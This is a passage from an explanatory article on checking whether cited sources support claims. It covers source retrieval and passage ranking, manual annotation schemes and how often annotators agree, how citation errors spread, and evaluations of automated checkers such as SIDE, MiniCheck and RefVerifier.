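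A fake reference can also contain a real identifier. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes references that combine a working link with a different work's title and authors. Its program therefore retrieves the closest real publication, then has a language model score how well the reference matches it from 0 to 10. Two cut-offs turn the score into "exact", "minor" or "major". If a link leads to a paper with a very different title, a second model reviews the case. The program was right about 88.9 per cent of its test references. However, a language model had made the errors in them, and 85 per cent of the original references were to physics papers on a single preprint server, where lookups are easy.

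Even a perfect check that cited sources exist would miss most faulty citations. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reviewed articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. Only 7 per cent of them cited fake sources, but more than two-thirds contained text that the cited source, though real, did not support.

### How many sources a program can open

The Wikimedia researcher who split up the Soundgarden sentence also measured how many sources a program can read. The researcher's pipeline, described on Wikimedia Phabricator, extracts the claim and the link from an edit, downloads the page, cleans the text and uses a language model to check whether the text supports the claim. The test began with 300 edits to English Wikipedia from December 2025 that Wikimedia's software had tagged as adding a reference.

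| Stage | Edits left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 300 | |
| Edit readable | 292 | 8 had since been deleted |
| Claim and link found | 251 | 20 citations had no link (books, for example), 13 edits had no new citation, 8 had no clear claim |
| Page answered normally | 192 | 46 pages refused the request or were missing, 13 never replied |
| Usable text | About 167 | Paywalls, text hidden in page elements, abstracts that need a click to reach the paper |

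The last figure is approximate because the researcher put the further loss at "another 10% or so", which would be about 25 of the 251 citations. In total, about 44 per cent of the edits dropped out before the model could judge them, which the researcher rounds to almost half. Excluding the 21 edits that gave the program no new citation to check, the loss is closer to 40 per cent.

These numbers depend on who requests the pages and when. The researcher ran the test from a personal laptop, using a program that identified itself openly, and noted that results vary from one run to the next. A site might treat a request from a data centre differently. Only five pages were missing, but more would be missing if the check came months after the edit.

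Partial coverage could still be useful. Editors added citations through the visual editor in 78,460 edits in December 2025. A program that could assess half of those edits would check about one a minute.

A more recent test shows how much access to scientific papers varies by field. In *Ref Verifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) tried to download 992 references from 23 papers. For each reference, they tried its identifier first, then several databases of free papers, and finally Google Scholar.

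| Field | References | Full text obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 275 | 86% |
| Physics | 119 | 86% |
| Mathematics | 140 | 52% |
| Biomedicine | 458 | 35% |
| All | 992 | 57.6% |

Better software could have obtained only some of the 421 papers the program failed to get, because 231 had no free copy on the web. Another 113 did have a free copy that the program missed, and finding them all would have raised the share of papers obtained to 69 per cent. The program obtained 90 per cent of the papers from 2020 to 2022 but only 45 per cent of those from before 2015.

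A download can also be the wrong document. The program compares the title on the first page with the reference, and an audit confirmed that 93 per cent of the 571 downloads were the cited work, so up to 40 may have been something else. A checker given the wrong paper will probably report that the claim is unsupported.

### Why a blocked page is not a failed citation

If a program cannot retrieve a source, it has not checked the citation and should not report that the citation failed verification. In the Wikimedia sample, 59 of the 251 pages were unavailable because the site refused the request, the page was missing or the server did not respond. A program that counted these as failures would fail nearly a quarter of the citations without checking their sources.

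Those false alarms would mostly affect books, subscription journals and newspapers with paywalls, which are often better sources than free web pages. To clear the flag, a newcomer could replace a good source with a worse one that the program can open. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, the researcher warns about false alarms from blocked pages for this reason.

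A page that shows only a paywall notice, or the first two paragraphs of an article, can return the same "success" code as a complete one, so checking for server errors is not enough. Reviewers who tried Mocan and colleagues' program reported that it sometimes retrieved only the free opening pages of a paper and then returned "Not Supported". A program should compare the title and length of the retrieved text with those expected from the reference, and return "could not check" if they don't match.

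For now, archived copies help with obtaining sources. When the Wikimedia researcher re-downloaded 66 sources from a volunteer's collection, 59 worked, including 33 copies in the Internet Archive. But some sites, including Reddit, have begun to block the Archive too.

### Reducing a page to its text

The code of a web page contains menus, adverts and legal notices as well as the article. The researcher removes this extra material with trafilatura, a free program that uses rules to recognise the main text. A volunteer's checking tool cleans pages less thoroughly and cuts every source off at 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words. If the evidence for a claim is on page 30 of a report, the tool will probably report the claim as unsupported.

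Menus left in the extracted text of a web page do little harm, since one supporting sentence is enough and a model can usually ignore the rest. Removing too much text is worse. In the researcher's trial on 37 claims, an open model wrongly flagged five supported claims, two of them because cleaning had removed the date from the text.

Scientific papers are usually PDFs. If a PDF contains only scanned images, Mocan and colleagues first run character recognition on it.

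### Ranking the passages

A paper or report may contain hundreds of sentences, with only one or two relevant to the claim. Programs commonly split the text into short passages, rank them by how well they match the claim, and pass only the top few to the model that assesses whether the source supports the claim.

**Keyword ranking** scores a passage by the words it shares with the claim. In the usual formula, BM25, rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages lose points because they are more likely to contain the claim's words by chance. For the Rivertown claim, "absence" and "breakfasts" would count for a lot and "in" for almost nothing. But a sentence saying that pupils missed fewer days would score zero.

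**Embedding similarity** can find that sentence. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and the program measures how similar the claim's list is to the passage's. This method can miss details, so a sentence reporting a fall of 21 per cent may score nearly as high as one reporting a fall of 12 per cent.

Newer search methods do not always find more of the evidence than older ones. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on claims from Wikipedia biographies, using a language model's choice of evidence as the answer key. BM25's top five sentences included 68 per cent of the evidence in the cited source, compared with 61 per cent for an embedding model with 1.5 billion parameters. ColBERTv2 did best, at 76 per cent. It compares the claim with each sentence word by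 word instead of reducing each text to a single list of numbers.

Many programs combine the two kinds of ranking. Their scores can't simply be added, because BM25 might give a passage 14 points and an embedding model 0.7. **Reciprocal rank fusion** ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in each list:

score = sum over the lists of 1 / (k + rank)

The constant k is often 60. With that value, a passage ranked second in both lists scores 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323, slightly more than a passage ranked first in one list and fifth in the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.0318. With k = 0, the second passage would score higher, at 1.2 against 1.0. A large k therefore favours passages that both methods rank fairly high over one that only a single method ranks first.

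After this fast first pass, a slower model can read the claim together with each top-ranked passage and reorder the passages. Mocan and colleagues used 65 citations of biomedical papers to measure how often the top three passages included one that annotators had marked as evidence. They did so 52 per cent of the time with embeddings alone and 69 per cent with a strong reranker added. On abstracts, which contain much less text to search, embeddings reached 94 per cent. Retrieval errors also affected the verdicts. One model's accuracy fell from 73 to 64 per cent when it received the program's top three passages instead of the annotators' choice.

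Evidence is harder to find when it is spread across several sentences. When two or three sentences together supported a claim, ColBERTv2's results on Walden and colleagues' biographies fell by 12 to 20 points with each extra sentence. Those sentences were on average 8.7 sentences apart, so a short passage would rarely contain them all. The published version of *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026) reports that such evidence remains a challenge even for recent rerankers that reason before answering.

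### Abstract, selected sentences or full text

A checker could avoid searching for the relevant passage by reading only the abstract or the full paper. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these options on 222 citations from leading science journals, which human annotators had judged against the cited papers. It sorts their labels into supported, contradicted and impossible to substantiate, and counts partial support as contradiction. It also uses 1,182 scientific claims from an older dataset, SciFact, but the annotators of that dataset had seen only abstracts, so full text could not help there.

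Fine-tuning helped on both. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model called 87 per cent of the SciFact samples supported, often because the claim and the abstract merely shared a topic. It accepted a claim about vitamin B12 although the abstract never mentioned the vitamin. Training raised its average F1 on SciFact abstracts from 0.36 to 0.87, slightly above the best prompted model's 0.85. On the journal citations, which are closer to real checking, the scores were much lower:

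| What the model reads | Prompted Qwen-Plus | Fine-tuned Qwen, 7 billion | Fine-tuned Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Ten sentences that resemble the abstract, plus the abstract | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Ten sentences that resemble the claim | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Full text | 0.35 | Not tested | Not tested |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the full text helps and that the best way to choose sentences from it is by their similarity to the abstract. This is odd, because the model then receives the same ten sentences whatever the claim is, and those sentences presumably repeat much of the abstract.

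The figures support the conclusion only weakly. In three of the four fine-tuned comparisons, adding sentences gave a lower score than the abstract alone. The advantage of abstract-guided selection came mainly from citations that were impossible to substantiate. For contradicted citations, which a checker most needs to catch, selecting sentences using the claim did slightly better with both fine-tuned models, although every F1 for that label was below 0.25. SciBERT, a much smaller and older model, beat all of them with an average of 0.53. With only 222 citations, most of them sound, a few different answers could change the ranking.

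Searching with the claim has a weakness: it favours passages that agree with the claim. A search for "free breakfasts cut absence by 12 per cent" would find the sentence in source [1] that reports the fall, but might rank the caveat about its cause much lower. One of Huang and colleagues' other methods is meant to correct this. A language model writes two imaginary pieces of evidence, one for the claim and one against it, and the program searches with both as well as with the claim. On the journal citations, the F1 for contradicted claims was 0.24 with this method and 0.17 with rank fusion. The gain and the sample are both small, but searching for the opposite of a claim makes sense when looking for errors.

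The poor result for full text may also be out of date, since it came from a single prompted model released in April 2025. Mocan and colleagues now give the whole paper to a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Terra, by default. That model found the annotated evidence 68 per cent of the time, about as often as their best reranker did.

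## Judging by hand whether a source supports a claim

After isolating a claim and opening its source, a checker has to decide whether the source supports the claim. Researchers have done this by hand since the 1980s, mostly for citations in medical journals.

### Checking the Rivertown claim

The procedure below draws on two projects. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) had five life-science students judge 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited papers. In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had paid online workers judge sentences from Wikipedia against the web pages they cite.

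1. Split the claim into components before opening the source. Someone who has already read the source may unconsciously interpret the claim in whatever way fits it.
2. Read the whole source, including the methods and limitations, and find the passages that bear on each component. Sarol and colleagues told their students to read each paper carefully before judging any citation to it.
3. Ask whether an ordinary reader would accept each component after the words "according to this source". If not, record whether the source contradicts the component or doesn't cover it.
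4. Mark the words in the claim that go beyond the source, as the Wikipedia workers did.
5. Give the claim an overall verdict, and keep the passages and component verdicts with it so that someone else can check the decision.

For the opening Rivertown sentence, assume that the first page of source [1] gives 2021 as the year of publication.

| Component | What source [1] contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
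| The source is a 2021 study of free breakfasts and absence | The date and a description of the study | Supported |
| Absence fell by 12 per cent | That figure, for three pilot schools | Supported |
| It fell in Rivertown's schools generally | Nothing about the town's other schools | Not covered |
| The study found that the breakfasts caused the fall | A statement that the fall cannot be attributed to the breakfasts | Contradicted |

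The overall verdict is partial support, and the words that go too far are "cut" and "Rivertown's schools".

The verdict on the cause depends on how the writer phrased the sentence. "A 2021 study found that free breakfasts cut absence" is a claim about the study, and the researchers expressly denied finding that. If the writer had put "Free breakfasts cut absence by 12 per cent [1]", the right verdict on the cause would be "not covered", because the researchers said only that their data couldn't show an effect, not that there is none.

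A corrected sentence would be more informative for the writer than the label "partial support": "A 2021 study recorded a 12 per cent fall in absence at three Rivertown schools with free breakfasts, but could not establish whether the breakfasts caused it."

### The same claim under different schemes

The simplest scheme has two labels, supported and not supported. Research on scientific claims often uses "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", which separates a source that contradicts the claim from one that doesn't address it. Kamoi and colleagues used "supported", "partially supported" and "not supported", which show whether the source backs all, some or none of a claim, but not whether it contradicts the unsupported part. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, classified 250 citations as full support, partial support, no support or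 impossible to substantiate.

Medical studies usually divide quotation errors into major and minor ones. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, defines a major error as a citation whose source contradicts the claim, fails to substantiate it or is unrelated to it. For example, one paper cites a source for a classification of muscles in the left side of the heart, but the source deals with the right side and contains no such classification. Minor errors are oversimplifications, generalisations and trivial slips, such as "42 patients" where the source has 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

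Sarol and colleagues use one label for accurate citations and seven for errors. The major errors are contradicting the source, failing to substantiate the claim and citing something irrelevant. The minor ones are oversimplifying, misquoting a number, citing a paper that took the information from elsewhere, and leaving it unclear what the citation is for. If several labels fit, the annotator picks the most serious.

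| Scheme | Label for the Rivertown sentence |
|---|---|
| Supported or not | Not supported |
| Supports, refutes, not enough information | Refutes |
| Supported, partially supported, not supported | Partially supported |
| Full, partial, none, impossible to substantiate | Partial or none, depending on how serious the causal error seems |
| Major or minor error | Either |
| One accurate label and seven kinds of error | Contradicts the source, a major error |

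The Rivertown writer's sentence could be a major or a minor error because Mogull's definitions overlap. The writer contradicted the source, which is a major error, but also drew a conclusion that the cited researchers were unwilling to draw, which is a minor one.

Smith and Cumberledge label a claim "impossible to substantiate" when no outside source could back it, not when the checker couldn't open the source. In Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’*, Cumberledge describes papers whose whole methods section was one sentence saying that the researchers had used another paper's methods. The cited paper can't show that later researchers followed its methods. This label covered 12.9 per cent of all the citations, about half of those that Smith and Cumberledge counted as errors. Many other checkers would probably have accepted these citations.

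### What happens when researchers merge labels

Researchers often merge labels to make results easier to compare or to give a program a simpler task. The share of claims that fail can then depend heavily on how they classify partial support. In one part of Kamoi and colleagues' data, 33.0 per cent of the claims were supported, 54.7 per cent partially supported and 12.3 per cent not supported. Counting partial support as a failure would raise the share of failed claims from about an eighth to two-thirds.

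Labelling each component of a claim separately reduces the problem of partial support but does not remove it. Of the components, 55.8 per cent were supported, 18.2 per cent partially supported and 25.9 per cent not supported, so the failure rate is 44 per cent if partial support counts as failure and 26 per cent if it does not. These figures do not describe Wikipedia as a whole, because Kamoi and colleagues deliberately removed claims that a fairly weak program had judged fully supported.

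A claim in this collection counts as supported only if all its components are supported, and the average claim has three. Long sentences are therefore more likely to be labeled "partial" than short ones, even if the writer took equal care over both.

Huang and colleagues merged "partial" with "unsubstantiated" because they wanted to detect errors, not grade them. That makes sense for deciding which citations a person should look at. But it gives a paper that miscounts two patients the same label as one that reports the opposite of its source, so a count of "contradictions" based on the merged label would be misleading.

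Sarol and colleagues merged their eight labels into three because programs performed poorly on the finer distinctions. The resulting "Not accurate" class contained 901 citations. Nearly half of them (417) were there only because the annotators couldn't tell what the writer was citing the source for, so those citations may not misreport anything.

### Recurring hard cases

Writers often drop the hedges in their sources. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) gives an example from research on a muscle disease. One paper proposed that certain protein deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unhedged claim that the deposits come before other damage. The topic and the order of events match, so a reader who skims will probably accept the citation. Partial support seems the fairest verdict, because the source presents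 the idea only as a possibility.

Reporting a correlation as a cause is harder to spot when the source has no caveat. Suppose source [1] had compared pupils who ate breakfast with pupils who didn't, and found that the first group missed fewer days. "Breakfast reduces absence" would still go too far, since children from more settled homes might be more likely both to eat breakfast and to attend school. The checker has to look at the study's design as well as its wording. If the researchers had chosen at random which schools got breakfasts, the causal claim might be fair even if they wrote only "associated with".

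A claim can also cover more than its source does. Mogull cites a paper which stated that blood levels of retinol, a form of vitamin A, had no association with later cancer. The study it cited had looked only at breast cancer. Mogull's criteria class this as a minor error, on the ground that it doesn't significantly change the original statement. That is hard to accept, because someone interested in lung cancer would come away with a finding about it that the study doesn't support. The researcher on Wikimedia Phabricator considered a smaller case borderline, in which an editor wrote "many" and the source gave only a few examples.

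Writers leave out facts that they expect readers to know. A British newspaper report from May 1985 that the Prime Minister had opened a school supports the claim that Margaret Thatcher opened it. Kamoi and colleagues examined 50 claims with full or partial support and found that 8 per cent depended on background knowledge and another 68 per cent on some other inference. A checker who accepted only close restatements would have rejected about three-quarters of them. A sensible rule is to let the reader supply a fact if it is undisputed and easy to look up, unless the citation is meant to prove that fact.

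A newspaper's date should count as part of the source even if it appears only above the article. On a web page, though, the checker needs to make sure the date shows when the article was published, not when it was last updated.

Some claims are conclusions that no single source draws. For example, a writer might infer from two contract dates that Soundgarden signed before a rival band. An essay can include such conclusions, but Wikipedia's rule against combining sources may not allow them. The Wikimedia researcher also rejects claims that look like an editor's own conclusion from one source. One such claim was that walls on future space missions may be coated with paint made from radiation-resistant fungi. The source discussed these paints in connection with space travel, but the researcher found nothing in it about future missions and marked the claim unsupported.

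If the Rivertown writer had cited a review article that repeats the 12 per cent figure, the citation would be indirect. The review would support the claim, because it contains the figure. But *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) points out that indirect citations make a statement harder to trace, can pass on errors and may give credit to the wrong people. Researchers don't agree on how to count them. Of the 15 medical studies that Mogull reanalysed, four counted indirect citations as errors, four reported them separately and seven didn't report them at all. Reporting them separately seems best, because the claim may be accurate even though the source was poorly chosen.

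Finally, some citations only provide background. Jergas and Baethge discuss sentences like "for a long time psychiatrists have debated X", followed by references. Strictly, such a sentence needs a source reporting that the debate has gone on for a long time, but they accepted papers that were themselves part of the debate, as most readers probably would. Judging support is harder when a marker such as [2–5] follows a sentence that makes several statements. Sarol and colleagues' students often couldn't tell what such citations were for, and this was the error they labelled most often, at 13.6 per cent of all citations.

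### How well annotators agree

Agreement between annotators varies a lot across studies. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, found an average kappa of 0.73 in seven medical studies, ranging from 0.61 to 0.96. Kamoi and colleagues' workers reached 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two annotators. Sarol and colleagues' students reached only 0.18 on their first ten papers and 0.31 on the next twenty.

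The students had the hardest job because they chose among eight labels and had to search full scientific papers on topics outside their specialties. The Wikipedia workers chose among three labels, judged components that a program had already separated, and used sources averaging about 120 sentences. The medical average may overstate agreement between raters, since it comes from only seven of the 46 studies in the review, and researchers whose raters disagreed badly may have been less willing to report the figure.

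Major errors are probably easier to agree on than minor ones. The 2015 review found only one study that reported agreement on major and minor errors separately, and its kappa for minor errors was 0.26. At that kappa, two people who each found ten minor errors in the same 100 citations would agree on only about three.

Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or oversight. Sarol and colleagues' students often picked different passages as evidence, with a kappa of 0.20 at first and 0.37 later. Two people who rely on different passages can reach different verdicts even if they share the same standard. Agreement on both passages and labels rose as the students gained experience and the guidelines improved, so they were evidently making mistakes that training could correct. General inattention seems unlikely, though, because the same students had a kappa of 0.96 on the much easier task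 of identifying which sentences in the citing paper discussed the source.

More care would not settle the remaining disagreements, because people haven't agreed on how much support is enough. Sarol and colleagues report that deciding whether a writer had oversimplified a finding or failed to substantiate the claim was partly subjective. That decision determines whether the error counts as minor (oversimplification) or major (failure to substantiate).

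Two experienced people in the Wikimedia Phabricator discussion use different rules to label claims. The researcher marks a claim as unsupported if it looks like the editor's own conclusion, even when the source backs part of it. A volunteer who builds checking tools marks as partial any claim that isn't clearly supported or unsupported. They could read the article on fungal paint equally carefully and still label the claim differently.

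Careful readers seem to mostly agree on whether a source supports a claim when they share a set of rules. Kamoi and colleagues judged 50 of the Wikipedia claims themselves, and their judgments of whether a claim was fully supported matched the workers' combined labels 92 per cent of the time. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had designed the task.

None of these studies measures how much disagreement comes from each cause. Researchers could find out by showing the same passage to annotators who disagree and asking them to judge again. Any remaining disagreement would mostly be about the standard. Missed passages probably cause much of the disagreement over whether a source contains any support, while the unsettled standard probably matters more when annotators disagree over whether support is full or partial. Anyone starting a checking project should therefore decide how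 to treat the hard cases before labelling anything.

### How small distortions become accepted facts

A minor error may do little harm in one paper, but it can spread when other writers cite that paper. Greenberg traced this process for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and classified the 675 citations between them as supportive, neutral or critical.

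Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B.

One study found neither β amyloid nor the protein it comes from in three of five patients, and found them in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this study as confirming the claim. Within ten years, those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive paths, or chains of references. That number overstates the problem, because paths multiply much faster than papers do. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold. Still, a great many chains rested on a confirmation that the study's data hardly provided.

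Some papers also restated hypotheses as facts. The idea that β amyloid builds up before other damage appears in 27 papers, which give 37 citations for it. Some of these papers state the idea as fact but cite papers that only proposed it. Nine of the citations are to papers that contain nothing about the order of events.

A reader who opened each source could catch all these errors but would miss other distortions, because citations that are each accurate can together give a false picture. Ten of the papers had original data on whether the molecules were present in patients' muscle. Four of them supported the claim and received 94 per cent of the citations to this group, while the other six weakened or refuted it. Four review articles by one research group added no new data, yet 95 per cent of all citation paths ran through them.

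Greenberg then simulated a network in which every paper that made the claim also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities, meaning they were among the papers on which citations converged. This suggests that selective citation was enough to give the claim its standing, though Greenberg didn't run a similar test for misquotation.

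Greenberg analysed belief in the claim and did not test experimentally whether it was true. Classifying the citations required the kind of judgement that annotators disagree on, and a second person checked only 17 per cent of the papers.

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied Greenberg's approach to 3,693 documents. They traced two common figures, that irrigation produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70 per cent of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5 per cent of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the citation paths ended in a document that had no supporting data or didn't contain the figure.

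Many of the individual changes were small, such as one writer turning "40–45%" into "40%". Others replaced water *withdrawn* with water *consumed*, which matters more because some withdrawn water flows back into rivers and can be reused. The changes made uncertain statements firm along 9 per cent of the paths and firm statements uncertain along about 8 per cent.

When a source gives a figure without any data, the checker should therefore look up the source's own citation too. If a government report cited the Rivertown article for the claim that free breakfasts cut absence by 12 per cent, it would be quoting the article correctly. But someone checking the report would find the researchers' caveat only by also reading the article's own source, [1].

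## Automatic support checkers and how well they do

A support checker compares a claim with text from its cited source and returns a verdict. Most rely on **textual entailment**. One text entails another if someone who accepted the first would conclude that the second is true. This is close to the "according to" test.

### From two texts to a verdict

An entailment model reads a passage and a claim together. It gives a raw score to each of three verdicts: the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). It then turns the scores into probabilities:

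probability of a verdict = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over the three verdicts

Suppose the passage comes from source [1] and the claim is that absence fell in Rivertown's schools generally. With invented scores of 2.0 for neutral, 0.5 for entailment and −0.5 for contradiction, the probabilities are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. The most probable label is "neutral", which matches the human verdict of "not covered".

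Many checkers need only two verdicts. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a family of small checkers that treat both contradiction and neutral as "unsupported" and accept a claim if its score is above 0.5. Raising that threshold catches more faulty citations but also flags more sound ones.

General language models usually write their verdict in words. They can add a confidence figure if the prompt asks for one, but they generate it as text too, and it may not behave like a probability.

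### How the combining rule changes the verdict

If a checker scores each component of a claim separately, it needs a rule for turning the scores into one verdict. The Rivertown sentence has four components, and an entailment model might give them these (invented) probabilities of support:

- The source is a 2021 study of breakfasts and absence: 0.97
- Absence fell by 12 per cent: 0.95
- It fell in Rivertown's schools generally: 0.17
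- The study found that breakfasts caused the fall: 0.05

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four | 0.535 | Supported |
| Lowest of the four | 0.05 | Not supported |
| All four multiplied together | 0.008 | Not supported |
| Number above 0.5 | 2 of 4 | Partially supported |

Averaging the component scores is the worst way to combine them, because high scores on two easy components can hide the false one that matters. Multiplying them penalizes long sentences. A claim with ten components that each score 0.9 gets 0.35 and fails, although every part of it looks sound. Taking the lowest score suits a strict checker, and counting the supported components suits one that reports partial support.

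When the evidence is spread over several passages, as in the Soundgarden example, the checker should find the best passage for each component of the claim before it takes the lowest score. But combining passages this way can lead it to accept a false claim, for instance if the date comes from another band's contract.

Splitting a text into components also requires many more checks. *MiniCheck* cites a test in which biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 components each. Checking every component against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements per biography.

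Even with the same verdicts, a checker's published accuracy can depend on how researchers count partial support. Mocan and colleagues tested RefVerifier, their tool for scientific manuscripts, on four datasets that have no "partially supported" label. They counted that verdict once as "supported" (lenient) and once as "not enough information" (strict):

| Dataset | Where its errors come from | Lenient accuracy | Strict accuracy |
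|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Claims with contradictions labelled by people | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Sarol and colleagues' biomedical citations | Real papers | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| SCitance | Refutations written by a language model | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| SciCiteVal | Deliberate distortions | 0.66 | 0.39 |

The 40-point gap on the biomedical citations means that the tool labelled at least 40 per cent of them "partially supported" when the label in the answer key was "supported". Neither way of counting measures how useful the tool would be. A reviewer would probably look at an oversimplified citation that the tool labelled "partially supported", but both methods count that label as wrong because the answer key puts oversimplification in the same class as contradiction.

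### Why similar wording is not enough

Early programs looked for bad citations by measuring how similar the claim was to the source. This can catch a citation to an unrelated paper, but it doesn't distinguish agreement from disagreement. "Absence never fell by 12 per cent in three pilot schools" shares 10 of its 11 words with "Absence fell by 12 per cent in three pilot schools". A fair paraphrase, "Pupils at three schools missed about an eighth fewer days", shares only two. Counting shared words would pass the denial and flag the paraphrase. Embeddings handle the paraphrase better, but the denial still scores high because it is about the same subject.

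To learn whether a source supports a claim or merely shares its topic, a model needs examples in which the topic matches but the verdict varies. David Wadden and colleagues released a dataset of such examples for science, SciFact, in 2020. It pairs each expert-written claim with an abstract, a verdict and the sentences that justify the verdict. SciFact is still a standard test, but an easy one. One model scored 0.91 on it but only 0.72 on citations from real biomedical papers, where writers put several statements in one sentence and the evidence may be anywhere in the source.

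### SIDE and its test with readers

Meta's SIDE was the first large attempt to check Wikipedia's citations this way. Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, describe a program that both looks for doubtful citations and suggests replacements:

1. It takes the text before the citation marker as the claim, along with the titles of the section and article.
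2. It searches a stored copy of 134 million web pages with a keyword method and an embedding method, and keeps 100 passages from each.
3. A fine-tuned relative of BERT scores the claim against every passage of the current source and of the candidates. A page's score is that of its best passage.
4. If a candidate scores higher than the current source, SIDE suggests it.

The researchers had few labelled examples of bad citations, so they trained the scoring model to rank the source that Wikipedia cites above other pages from the search. The model may therefore have learned partly what a typical Wikipedia source looks like.

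To test SIDE, its developers mixed citations from featured articles with citations that editors had tagged "failed verification", and ranked them by score. At a cut-off that caught 15 per cent of the tagged citations, about 90 per cent of the citations SIDE flagged were ones editors had tagged. For a version that read only the first two or three passages of each source, the figure was about 80 per cent. But a rule that looked only at the length of the web address also did surprisingly well, because many of the tagged citations led to something like a newspaper's home page. Part of SIDE's success may therefore come from easy cases.

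The researchers also asked crowd workers to compare the source SIDE suggested with the one Wikipedia cited for 2,016 claims. For the tenth of citations that SIDE scored as most doubtful, the workers preferred SIDE's source 70 per cent of the time. Agreement among the workers was poor, with a kappa of 0.2 on which source was better and 0.11 on whether Wikipedia's source supported the claim.

A follow-up found those labels unreliable. The researchers reread 136 sources in which the workers had found no evidence, and confirmed the label in only 41.3 per cent of cases. Another 30.2 per cent of the sources fully supported the claim. The workers had seen one passage from each source, but in nearly half of the fully supported cases the evidence was spread over several passages.

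Wikipedia users then tried a demonstration that covered only citations SIDE had scored as doubtful and didn't show which source came from SIDE and which from Wikipedia. In the preprint, 43 users had made 106 judgements, choosing SIDE's source 26 per cent of the time, Wikipedia's 16 per cent and neither about 39 per cent. Scientific American gives later figures of 21 per cent for SIDE and 10 per cent for Wikipedia, and reports that 39 per cent "did not have a preference". If the later test offered the same choices as the preprint's, those people had rejected both sources rather than having no preference between them.

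Either way, SIDE was better at finding doubtful citations than at repairing them. Meta presented it mainly as a way to direct editors to the citations most likely to be flawed, so they wouldn't have to search through thousands of good ones. The readers' test supports that use.

### Small dedicated checkers

*MiniCheck* came from work on a different problem, checking whether chatbots' answers and summaries stick to their sources. It was designed to match GPT-4, then a leading general model, at a fraction of the cost.

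The method depends on training examples written by GPT-4. GPT-4 takes a component such as "absence fell by 12 per cent" and writes two sentences that support it only in combination, perhaps "Pupils missed 500 days in the autumn term" and "They missed 440 in the spring term". It then writes a short document that supports the claim by including both sentences, and another that fails to support it because one is left out. The two documents are nearly identical, so a model can't learn to tell them apart by topic and has to combine the sentences and detect when one is missing.

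A model with 770 million parameters, trained on about 14,000 examples of this sort and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, matched GPT-4 across ten collections of labelled claims at one four-hundredth of the cost. It didn't need to split the claims first. According to a summary of *ThinknCheck*, a later version with 7 billion parameters scored 77.4 on the same collections, compared with 75.9 for GPT-4o. ThinknCheck's own checker has only 1 billion parameters and writes a short justification before its verdict.

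However, language models wrote the claims in nine of the ten collections. The researcher writing on Wikimedia Phabricator tried the small MiniCheck on claims that people had added to Wikipedia and found that it "did not seem effective", but gave no figures. The length of the sources may be one reason, since the documents that GPT-4 wrote for training average under 200 words and a cited web page can run to several thousand.

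### A checker for whole manuscripts

RefVerifier, from September 2026, leaves the verdict to GPT-5.6 Terra, the general model that also searches the cited paper. The prompt contains different instructions for different kinds of claim, such as causal or statistical ones, and relaxes the standard for hedged claims, so "may reduce absence" needs less backing than "reduces absence". The model chooses one of four verdicts:

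- **Supported**: the evidence directly confirms the claim.
- **Partially supported**: the evidence backs some of the claim, but the claim overstates it slightly, misses a nuance or shifts its scope.
- **Not supported**: the evidence refutes or contradicts the claim.
- **Not enough information**: the tool could not reach a confident verdict from the source.

These labels could mislead a journal editor. If a writer cites a real but irrelevant paper, the paper neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so the strict verdict is "not enough information", which sounds as if the tool failed. Under Mogull's scheme for medical papers, the same citation would be a major error.

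Mocan and colleagues tested the tool on 145 pairs of a citing sentence and a reference, taken from eight manuscripts. It agreed with their annotator on 71 per cent of the pairs. In most disagreements, the tool chose "partially supported" and the annotator chose "supported", which happened for 25 of 118 claims. The 118 are probably the claims that the annotator considered supported, in which case a program that always answered "supported" would have agreed with the annotator on 81 per cent of the 145 pairs. The tool would still be more useful than such a program, which could never catch an error. But the test had only one annotator and few bad citations, so it can't establish how many errors the tool catches.

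The tool took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, most of it spent fetching the cited papers. A reviewer can click a verdict to see the explanation and then open the cited paper at the highlighted passage. Eleven experienced reviewers who tried the tool found it useful, but nearly all would recheck a "not supported" verdict themselves.

### Following a citation back to the source's own sources

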